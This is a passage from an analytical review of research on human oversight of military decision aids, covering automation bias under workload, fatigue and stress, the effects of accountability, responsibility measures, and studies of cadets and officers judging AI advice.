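The warning reduced trust by similar amounts at both workloads. Among participants who had read it, those with the heavier workload accepted nearly 50% more recommendations than those with the lighter one, although they did not trust the software more.

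This fits Hockey's account if participants kept up the defence of their area by giving up careful control of each fighter. But accepting doubtful advice may have been sensible. Someone who cannot direct every fighter by hand may do better to send a few to the wrong place than to leave them circling. The results don't show whether it was sensible here, because Daly only told participants about the attack and never falsified the recommendations. Busy participants used the suspect software more, but the experiment doesn't show that they made more mistakes or failed to detect a deception.

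Serving pilots showed a similar pattern in a US Army study. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators do four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Higher reported workload was associated with more compliance with prompts to use the automation. Pilots who used the automation more performed better but did not report lower workload.

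Neither the pilots' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust in this system, measured on Jian and colleagues' 12-question scale, predicted how much they used it. With only 17 pilots, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. The link between workload and compliance is a correlation, but it agrees with Daly's result in a more experienced group.

Monotony is the problem at the other end of Hancock and Warm's range. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describes military drone missions as often so monotonous that operators become tired, bored and easily distracted. Wohleber cites a 2005 experiment by Gunn and colleagues in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings over the course of a simulated target search that lasted just over half an hour.

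These studies separately support the model's predictions for low and high demand. To test the shape of the whole curve, an experimenter would have to give the same people the same checking task at many levels of demand, from an almost empty screen to a queue too long to clear. Daly's comparison of two levels can show that load affects performance, but not where performance starts to collapse.

### A night without sleep

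In a 2011 study by Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, tired people were less inclined to let the machine do the work. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. An aid diagnosed each fault and, for half the students, also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant readings.

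Across the two sessions the aid gave 36 correct diagnoses and then one wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. Students checked more throughout the night sessions, opening 97 per cent of the relevant readings compared with 92 per cent by day, and spent about 23 seconds on each diagnosis rather than 20.

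Hockey's account fits this result well, because the students protected their performance on the main task but reported more effort at night and responded more slowly to a secondary signal. Students with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it.

But the same account would also have fitted if the students had skipped the checks to save effort, and the researchers had seen reasons to expect either outcome. They suggested afterwards that the students may have checked to stay awake, which would work mainly when there is little else to do. The students also knew that the aid was imperfect, because the experimenters had told them to verify its diagnoses. A tired officer with a full queue and no such warning might behave differently.

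Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, used the same simulator to separate the effects of time of day from those of sleep loss. They tested 49 people at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. without keeping anyone up all night. The early group again monitored the system more and took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis, but this time the extra checking did not make their repairs more accurate. Across both groups, 17 per cent of attempted repairs were correct when the aid was wrong, compared with 89 per cent when it was right.

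Training may explain the difference. Reichenbach's students had a four-hour practice session and passed a test before the experiment began. Clegg's participants learned the simulator in under an hour, and some may have opened the right readings without knowing what they meant. In a separate task, people noticed a red warning light 64 per cent of the time at 5 a.m., compared with 85 per cent at 5 p.m. The drop occurred only when they were also doing difficult manual tracking, which suggests that they neglected the least important task.

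The effect of sleep loss also depends on the kind of check. According to the review *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), short-term sleep loss leaves performance on complex tasks with clear rules largely unharmed, because people find these tasks interesting and make an extra effort. It impairs decisions that involve the unexpected, or that require people to revise a plan or ignore distractions. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes a later laboratory experiment at Washington State University with results consistent with this.

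Unlike a diagnosis in the life-support simulator, a target file has no complete set of checks. A tired analyst might carefully compare the coordinates with the list of protected sites but not think to ask why there is a new wall across the compound.

### Threat

Experimenters cannot expose participants to enemy fire, so they usually induce stress through the threat of embarrassment. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, used this method with 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty. Half took the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people prepare a speech, deliver it and do mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges. The others did an undemanding version. Anxiety scores and levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the stressed group.

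Everyone then did 100 rounds of working out which number came next in a pattern. After choosing, they saw the choice of one of two AI partners and could change their own. One partner was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, though participants had been told that both were right about 90 per cent.

McGuire and Bernkopf expected stress to make people think less carefully and rely more on the AI, but it had no overall effect on reliance. Stressed and unstressed participants both followed the better partner more often, so they had learned something about how the two partners differed. Among the 63 men, stressed participants who did not know they would earn money for correct answers relied on the better partner less than unstressed participants who also did not know. This is the opposite of the prediction, but it comes from dividing a small sample into smaller groups and should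 be replicated before other work builds on it.

The design was a poor test of Easterbrook's idea because the task had few cues that participants could miss, with no photograph or date to check. The stress also came before the task, whereas a crew under attack has to decide while the threat is still present. The study did leave out time pressure, which avoided a common confusion, since hurried people may follow a machine only because they don't have time to do anything else.

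Recent studies reproduce only some of the conditions of combat. Ranes and colleagues tested military aviators under a heavy workload, but in a simulator, without physical danger. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians to prioritise imaginary casualties and found that they trusted an AI more when its choices matched their own. The decisions concerned life and death, but the researchers varied how the AI's explanations appeared, not participants' stress.

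Harsh field exercises have the opposite limitation. In 2005 Harris Lieberman and colleagues reported on 31 soldiers from elite US Army units who spent more than two days in a simulated combat exercise, in the heat and with very little sleep. Their vigilance, reaction time, memory and reasoning all became much worse. The soldiers had no decision aid, so the exercise cannot show whether they would have checked an aid's advice more, as the tired students did, or stopped checking altogether. It does suggest that experiments using mild stress are a poor guide to how much ability soldiers would have left for the job.

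### The Navy's programme on decisions under stress

The largest attempt to address these problems was the US Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which began in 1990 in response to the Vincennes shootdown. Psychologists and naval officers studied how the team in a warship's combat centre decides whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, using scenarios that combined ambiguous aircraft with time pressure and heavy workload.

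Jeffrey Morrison, Richard Kelly, Susan Hutchins and others designed a prototype display for the ship's commanding officer and the officer who directs its weapons. They had found that experienced officers usually recognise a familiar pattern or, if the evidence conflicts, try to construct a story that explains it. Officers seldom compare a list of options.

The display therefore showed an aircraft's recent movements as a picture, so officers did not have to remember a series of numbers. Another panel set out the evidence for and against the aircraft being a threat, and the assumptions each view required. If Easterbrook's account is right, this panel should help because it moves contrary evidence from the edge of the officer's attention to the centre.

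Pairs of experienced officers worked through simulated incidents with and without the display. The researchers recorded which defensive actions the officers took, when they took them, and what they said to each other. With the display, officers took more of the defensive actions the situation required and asked fewer questions to clarify what was happening.

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who also worked on TADMUS, taught naval teams to recognise signs of overload in one another and to pass on information before being asked. Team leaders learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation. Observers scored the teams' performance and teamwork in simulations, and the researchers counted how many messages offered information and how many requested it. In results published in 1999, trained teams performed better than untrained ones.

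*Stress-exposure training*, which James Driskell and Joan Johnston developed for the programme, prepares individuals in three stages. Trainees first learn how stress is likely to affect them, then practise skills for managing it, such as controlling their breathing or deciding what to attend to first. Finally, they do their real task while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure or extra work. The gradual increase is meant to build their confidence before conditions become severe.

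The method grew out of a clinical treatment for anxiety called stress inoculation. In 1996, Teri Saunders and colleagues combined 37 studies of that treatment, with 1,837 participants, and found that it reduced anxiety and, to a lesser extent, improved performance under stress. In a 2001 experiment, Driskell, Johnston and Eduardo Salas found that people who had trained under one source of stress also performed better under a different one. This matters to armed forces because instructors cannot reproduce everything a crew will meet in war.

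TADMUS did not test how often officers accepted a machine's wrong recommendation. Its display organised evidence and left the officers to interpret it, so better results with the display do not show that they would have caught a faulty identification. The team training is indirectly relevant to oversight. An analyst who volunteers that a track is climbing gives the officer a reason to question the label "hostile", but this helps only if the officer is still willing to change their mind.

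### Exhaustion among drone crews

Some of these conditions are common among military drone crews. In a US Air Force survey made public in 2011, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. They attributed it mostly to long hours, changing shifts and too few staff, and less often to combat.

Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators for a 2014 study, and 4.3 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental-health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments. Medical records may understate distress in both groups, because pilots who seek help risk losing permission to fly.

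These studies measure crews' wellbeing, which is a good reason to improve their hours whatever the effect on their decisions, but they don't measure decision quality. An exhausted crew might check a target more carefully, as Reichenbach's students did with their diagnoses, or might miss what a rested crew would see. An air force could test this by inserting simulated targets with known errors into training shifts and comparing how many errors exhausted and rested crews catch.

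## Experiments on accountability: whether being answerable makes people check

An air force can tell its crews that someone will review their decisions, even when it cannot give them more sleep. Policies on human oversight depend heavily on this kind of accountability because they assume that people who must answer for a strike will check more carefully before approving it. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1980s, and it holds only under conditions that are difficult to arrange in an army.

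### When having to answer improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if they believe the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they decided than what they decided.

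*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment that supported three predictions about why the audience's views and the timing of accountability matter. People who know what the audience thinks can simply agree with it, which takes little effort. People who don't know have to imagine objections from several sides, so they think more carefully. People who have already committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

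An officer may check approvals more carefully if told before a shift that a board will review them, but is more likely to look for reasons why an approval was sound if first told of the board after a strike has gone wrong. Philip Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment (*The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, 2017).

Extra effort can even do harm. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to irrelevant details or avoided risk indiscriminately. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people err through inattention and already have what they need to do better, and that it tends to increase a bias when the biased choice is also the easiest to justify. For an operator, the easiest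 choice to justify may well be the one the machine recommends. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation has a strong defence if the army tested the system and ordered its use, whereas one who wrongly overrules it can point only to their own judgment.

Accountability may also change which errors people make without reducing the total. As Tetlock and Mellers point out, pressure can move an analyst's criterion but cannot make ambiguous evidence clear. Suppose a review board investigates only wrongful strikes, and an operator who used to consider wrongful strikes and misses equally bad comes to treat wrongful strikes as ten times as bad. In the earlier example of 68 alerts, the operator then attacks 5 hostile objects instead of 13, and no harmless ones instead of 3. With no wrongful strikes left to investigate, the board might conclude that operators had become better at identifying targets,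 although they had only become more reluctant to strike. The army may want them to be more reluctant, but it should know whether wrongful strikes fell for that reason or because identification improved.

### Judging the method or the result

A board can judge an operator on how they reached a decision or on whether it turned out to be right. Judging by results is unfair to an operator who checked everything but was unlucky, and it gives undeserved credit to one who approved a file without reading it and happened to be right. Tetlock and Mellers also describe how people manipulate targets based on results. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising earnings, produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services. An intelligence unit judged on accuracy could improve its score by making more easy predictions.

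The US intelligence standards of 2007, which Tetlock and Mellers quote, mostly concern method. They require analysts, for example, to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption and consider alternatives. People can come to follow such rules mechanically. An approver required to confirm the date of the newest photograph could tick the box without thinking about what might have changed since then.

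*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* points out that most of the evidence for judging people on their method rather than their results comes from single laboratory sessions on problems with known answers. Its own experiment followed more than a thousand volunteers who forecast world events over ten months. Those answerable for accuracy forecast better than those answerable for their reasoning, and the gap grew with time, but those answerable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

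Unlike most targeting cells, the forecasters eventually learned what had happened. If nobody can establish the facts, a board has little choice but to judge how the operator decided, but otherwise it has good reason to examine the outcome as well.

### Answering for mistakes made with an aid

In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of automation. They used the same kind of simulated flight and imperfect aid as in their 1999 study. They made some students answerable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their responses. Both groups made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not answerable for anything. Making students answerable for a different part of the job, such as how closely they followed a moving target with the joystick, did not reduce these errors.

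An army therefore has to choose carefully what its operators answer for. A targeting cell whose superiors ask every morning how many nominations it cleared is accountable for speed. If its officers behave like Skitka's students, this accountability will not make them more likely to check the images.

Skitka and colleagues attributed the omissions to lapses in vigilance, and the wrong actions partly to a failure to take the gauges into account and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgment. Skitka wrote in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that the students in the 1999 experiment who so often followed the aid against the gauges guessed that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. In that experiment, at least, the belief cannot have been simple overconfidence in the aid's record.

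*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test closer to military work. Fifty-two students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. This suggests that accountable students relied less on the worse aid. But with only about 13 students in each combination of aid and accountability, the study could easily have missed a real difference by chance.

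Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested about two dozen professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Unlike with the students, telling some of the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case trying to instil the feeling would not help.

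The instruction may have failed because airlines, regulators and colleagues already hold pilots to account, so being questioned in a simulator added little. The same could be true of officers, who work under military law. Pilots in the study also tended to remember seeing cues that confirmed the automation's message when no such cues had appeared. An operator could therefore honestly describe to a board confirming evidence that was never found, or a check that never took place. Records of what the operator opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than the operator's memory.

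### Feeling responsible when the software narrows the choice

Software can also affect whether operators feel responsible. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warned designers of military systems that an interface could weaken its user's sense of moral agency.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested one way this might happen. Their 274 online participants oversaw a delivery drone in ten short videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a problem such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the participant's group, an AI had greyed out none, two, four or five of them. Participants had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all.

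In the first nine videos, the AI always left the safe action available, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People with only one available action felt much less responsible than everyone else. The number of actions accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked ratings, a large effect. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about its causes. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Ratings of the developer did not change. Ratings of the AI's responsibility differed between people with one action and people with six, but the number of actions accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation.

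Choosing whether to take or refuse a single action is much like having an approval button, so this result is discouraging for armies that rely on the approver's sense of responsibility. People in that group refused in only about 3 per cent of decisions. They were right not to refuse in the first nine videos, because the action offered was always safe. The study cannot show whether they would have refused a bad recommendation if refusing could have saved the drone.

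In this experiment, a second option kept people feeling responsible but did not make the drone safer, because decisions became more accurate only when one option was left. Designers who always leave two options might therefore preserve the feeling of responsibility without improving safety. Faas and colleagues warn against "pseudo-choices" that give an overseer no real influence. No participant could have prevented the crash in their tenth video, yet those who had several useless options felt considerably more responsible for it than those who had one.

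The study measured how participants judged themselves minutes after an imaginary drone crash. Investigators, courts and the public might judge the same overseer differently.

### How much of the decision is the operator's

If feelings are a poor guide to influence, it would help to measure influence directly. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to do so, which produced the shares of 12 and 46 per cent in their later experiment with students. They ask how much uncertainty about the final decision remains once one knows the machine's output:

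human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the final decision, such as whether to strike, and Y is the machine's output. H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z|Y) is what remains once Y is known.

Suppose a machine says "strike" in half of all cases and "don't strike" in the other half, and the operator follows each kind of advice 95 per cent of the time. The final decisions also divide equally, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the advice can predict the decision with 95 per cent confidence, and the uncertainty that remains is

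−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The operator's share is therefore 0.29. It is larger than 5 per cent because the formula gives more weight to surprising events, such as the rare refusals. The next table shows the result for other operators with the same machine.

| Advice followed | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
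| 50% | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which gives a share of 1 to an operator who decides by tossing a coin and so follows the advice half the time. In their theoretical model, Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming that operators use their information perfectly, so any departure from the advice reflects something the operator knows. Real operators also depart from the advice through carelessness or misplaced confidence, and the formula counts those departures as responsibility too.

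The result also depends on which cases one counts. In the earlier example, the aid scans 1,000 objects and raises 68 alerts. If an operator approves 95 per cent of the alerts and attacks nothing else, the operator's share is about 0.06 over all 1,000 objects, because the machine has already excluded most of them. Over the 68 alerts alone, the share is 1, because the machine's answer is always "hostile" and so explains none of the variation in the operator's decisions. An army could cite the second figure as proof of human control and a critic could cite the first to dispute it, though both describe the same decisions. The full formula includes all of the machine's data, such as its confidence scores, which could lower the second figure.

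For an ideal operator, the share depends mainly on whether the operator or the machine is better at the task. Douer and Meyer calculate that it falls below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's. It rises again if the two weigh errors very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 10 per cent when their criteria are similar, and reaches 40 to 50 per cent when the criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. A review board that makes operators more afraid of wrongful strikes than the software's designers were would therefore increase the operators' influence, even if they became no better at identifying targets.

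By this measure, the operator can have the same share whether the system requires approval or allows a veto, because the same person receives the same information. But Douer and Meyer left time out of the model, and the two arrangements differ most when the operator runs out of time.

### Why a small share does not excuse the operator

Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal responsibility from *role responsibility*, the duties an organisation assigns to a person. An operator may have a duty to prevent wrongful strikes but almost no influence over whether they occur. Moral and legal responsibility differ from both. According to Faas and colleagues, a person is usually morally responsible only if their actions contributed to the harm and they understood enough about the situation. Legal liability depends on what the law requires of someone in that position.

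An operator who approves every nomination unread has a causal share of zero, since the machine's output predicts every decision. Few people would call that operator blameless, as the low share results from neglecting the duty to check. An operator who approves everything after careful checks that all confirm the machine's advice also has a share of zero, so the share does not show whether an operator checked.

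The measure is also an average over many decisions, but blame usually concerns one. Douer and Meyer describe an older approach that suits single events better. It gives a person a responsibility of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that person's choice to decide the outcome. If a strike needed one officer's approval and got it, N is 0 and the officer's responsibility is 1. If two officers approved it and either approval would have been enough, N is 1 for each, because the other would have had to refuse before their choice mattered, and each has a responsibility of one half. So the officer with an average share of 0.29 may be fully responsible, by this measure, for the strike that killed the wrong people.

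### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control. She called this position a *moral crumple zone* because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

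A later case shows both the strength of the argument and its limits. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the collision by watching the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing little about the complacency that the job encourages. The driver had real control in the last few seconds, but Uber had decided that one person would sit alone and watch a machine that rarely required her to intervene. People have done badly at this kind of monitoring in experiments since Mackworth's clock test.

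The military reply to Elish is that responsibility extends beyond the operator to commanders, who remain answerable for how their forces use a system. Commanders decide whether to use it in a town or only in open country, what error rate to accept and how many nominations one officer must clear in an hour. These decisions largely determine whether the officer can check anything, so if responsibility should follow control, much of it belongs to the commander.

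This is a persuasive account of who ought to answer, and Elish could accept all of it, because her claim is about who actually gets blamed. The law may not shift blame up to commanders either. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. If an operator makes an honest mistake on a machine's advice, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and software cannot commit one. Whether the commander is held responsible then depends on the army's willingness to investigate its own decisions about deployment, and when particular strikes are disputed, outsiders often cannot tell whether it has done so.

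### What an accountable operator needs

Accountability can make an operator want to check, but the operator also needs enough time. An officer who must clear 300 nominations in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each, with no allowance for breaks, and cannot do a two-minute check on every file, however strict the review board is. Routine acceptance becomes the rational response under such pressure, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*. A fair board would therefore consider who set the quota when it reviews the officer's decisions.

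The officer also needs information that the machine did not supply. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have significant causal responsibility only if they contribute something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information or better judgment about what to do. A strict board can make an officer spend longer examining the image the software used, but this will seldom reveal a mistake that is not visible in the image.

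Finally, the officer needs authority to refuse. Human-factors researchers call its absence a *responsibility–authority double bind*, in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the power to carry it out. An officer may have the power on paper but be discouraged from using it, for instance if every refusal requires a written justification and approvals require none. Armies also try to ensure that subordinates know what their commander wants. This is sensible in battle, but it removes one of Lerner and Tetlock's main conditions, that people do not know their audience's views. An officer who knows that the commander wants more targets struck can satisfy the commander by agreeing with the machine, whereas Skitka's students could trust the gauges without disappointing a superior.

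## Studies of cadets, soldiers and officers

Four recent studies tested or surveyed cadets, serving personnel or senior officers instead of civilian volunteers, and their main findings seem to conflict. American cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less often than other young people did. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from intelligence officers. Australian cadets made similar decisions whether or not AI labels appeared on their screens. Senior American officers said their trust in a military AI system would depend on its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died.

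None of the four studies found that military personnel defer blindly to machines. But only the two studies of cadets clearly included advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, and a study without such advice cannot show whether people catch a machine's mistakes.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft-identification task from Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

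Before receiving any advice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the young civilians managed 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

| | Young civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
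| Rounds in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| The same, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The higher of the two percentages for each group is the better estimate of how often people follow an AI that is wrong, because the lower one appears to include rounds in which the AI was right. Each person had five easier rounds, each with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with advice. The paper reports 516, which suggests that the cadets' 3.9 per cent is a share of all these rounds. The AI was wrong in about half of them, or 258, and 20 errors in 258 rounds is 7.8 per cent. This is close to the 8.3 per cent that the researchers' statistical model predicts after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions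 of AI. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18 per cent.

The cadets made only 20 errors, so the estimate for them is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. They do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The real gap between cadets and civilians may be wider. When the AI and the person's first answer were both wrong, the person had no right answer to give up. This happened more often to civilians because they made more mistakes. If first answers were as accurate in the test rounds as in the practice rounds, cadets gave up about 10 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and civilians about 35 per cent. These figures are rough because the test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not.

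Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The figures are not good evidence for this, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The totals are too large to include only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant.

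Such cases could account for most of the supposed aversion. The AI gave cadets right advice in about 258 rounds, and the paper counts aversion in 229 of them. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, the AI agreed with them in about 199 of the 258. That leaves about 30 of the 229 in which a cadet rejected a correction, too few for a reliable rate. The appendix does not separate rounds in which the AI agreed from those in which it disagreed, so the published figures do not show how averse either group was. The researchers caution that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

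### What made the cadets different

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets harder to mislead, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with AI, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets also differed from the civilians in many other ways. They had chosen a military career and been admitted to a selective academy, and they took the survey at a single American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries.

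The surveys were also taken three years apart. Many students in 2025 had used chatbots that make confident mistakes, which few people had done in 2022. The researchers reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not improved much. This is plausible for the average person but less so for university students, who are the relevant comparison. Testing civilian students in 2025 would have removed the problem. The researchers could isolate the effect of training by testing cadets on arrival and again before graduation, and civilian students on the same dates.

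The statistical model does little to explain the cadets' advantage. Once it accounted for cadet status, neither practice scores nor AI background significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. This makes it harder to attribute the advantage entirely to skill or knowledge of AI, at least as the survey measured them. Motivation, confidence or a habit of checking could have protected the cadets, but the model includes none of these.

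The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still in testing (8.5 and 4.6 per cent of the time). Young civilians responded about equally to both descriptions. Elsewhere the paper gives the cadets' overall rate of changing answers as 14 per cent, about twice what these figures imply, so the ratio is more useful than the rates.

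An army would want its officers to make this distinction if the descriptions were true. In the experiment the descriptions were uninformative, because both kinds of adviser were right half the time. If cadets give more weight to an adviser because they are told it passed its tests, their caution protects them less against a poorly tested system.

Advice that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than chance. Someone who ignored it would have avoided every error of automation bias and, on average, lost no accuracy. Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, but the study cannot show whether they would give proper weight to advice from a good system.

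The study did not test omission errors either, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. A cadet who rejects a wrong label might still overlook an aircraft because the software did not flag it.

### Labels beside a person with a camera

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an experiment that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran in August and September 2024. The participants, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, had to decide whether to shoot. Most were in their third year, and almost half had completed a course in military ethics.

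Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and used a mouse to aim and fire an imaginary remote-controlled gun to protect a patrol. In half of the clips, someone came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, in military or civilian clothes. In the other half, a man or woman walked past the patrol with a gun or a phone. The cadets were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and their briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons.

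A third of the scenarios had correct labels for what was on the screen, a third had incorrect labels, and a third had none. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a product that draws boxes round objects and names them. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the law of war and the rules for opening fire.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. They point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

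The published coefficients suggest a less comfortable reading. If the researchers used an ordinary logit model, as is usual for this kind of experiment, the coefficients imply roughly these rates of correct decisions, averaged over the other features of the clips:

| | Rifle or gun | Camera or phone |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the cabin, sharper video | 93% | 29% |
| Leaving the cabin, less sharp video | 82% | 14% |
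| Walking past, sharper video | 96% | 94% |
| Walking past, less sharp video | 98% | 87% |

On this reading, the cadets shot most of the people who came out of the cabin with a camera, and accurate labels did not reliably stop them. A clear message that the object was harmless would have helped most in those clips. In the clips of people walking past, cadets were nearly always right without help, so accurate labels could improve their decisions only slightly.

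The study could also have missed a moderate effect. In the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of correct labels, relative to the average clip, was zero, but within the margin of error they could have moved the 29 per cent figure to anywhere between about 22 and 38 per cent. The experiment can rule out a very large effect, but correct labels might still prevent about one in ten wrongful shots.

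The cadets may have been indifferent to the labels partly because the briefing warned them that labels could be wrong. It apparently did not say how often, so they had no basis for deciding how much weight to give the labels. Dobos and colleagues suggest that familiarity may also matter, since people have relied on their own eyes all their lives and hardly at all on AI labels. Some cadets may also have been too busy keeping the crosshair on the person to read a label.

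The labels were also limited to objects, while the rule for firing concerned intent. Even perfectly accurate labels would therefore have given the cadets only part of what they needed to decide whether to fire. In an area where civilians carry rifles, a correct "rifle" label does not justify a shot. A correct "camera" label is more useful because it removes the most obvious reason to shoot, but the cadets still had to interpret how the person was moving.

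As at West Point, the AI was wrong as often as it was right, so a cadet who ignored all the labels lost no advantage overall. The American cadets, however, had to confirm or change their answer after reading the advice, while the Australians could watch an entire clip without looking at a label. A label in the corner of a video is easier to ignore than a message that requires a second decision, so the format of the advice may matter as much as the user's attitude to AI.

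### A machine's nomination or an officer's

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the largest of the four studies and the closest to target approval. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published it online in July 2026. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

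*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The experiment found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

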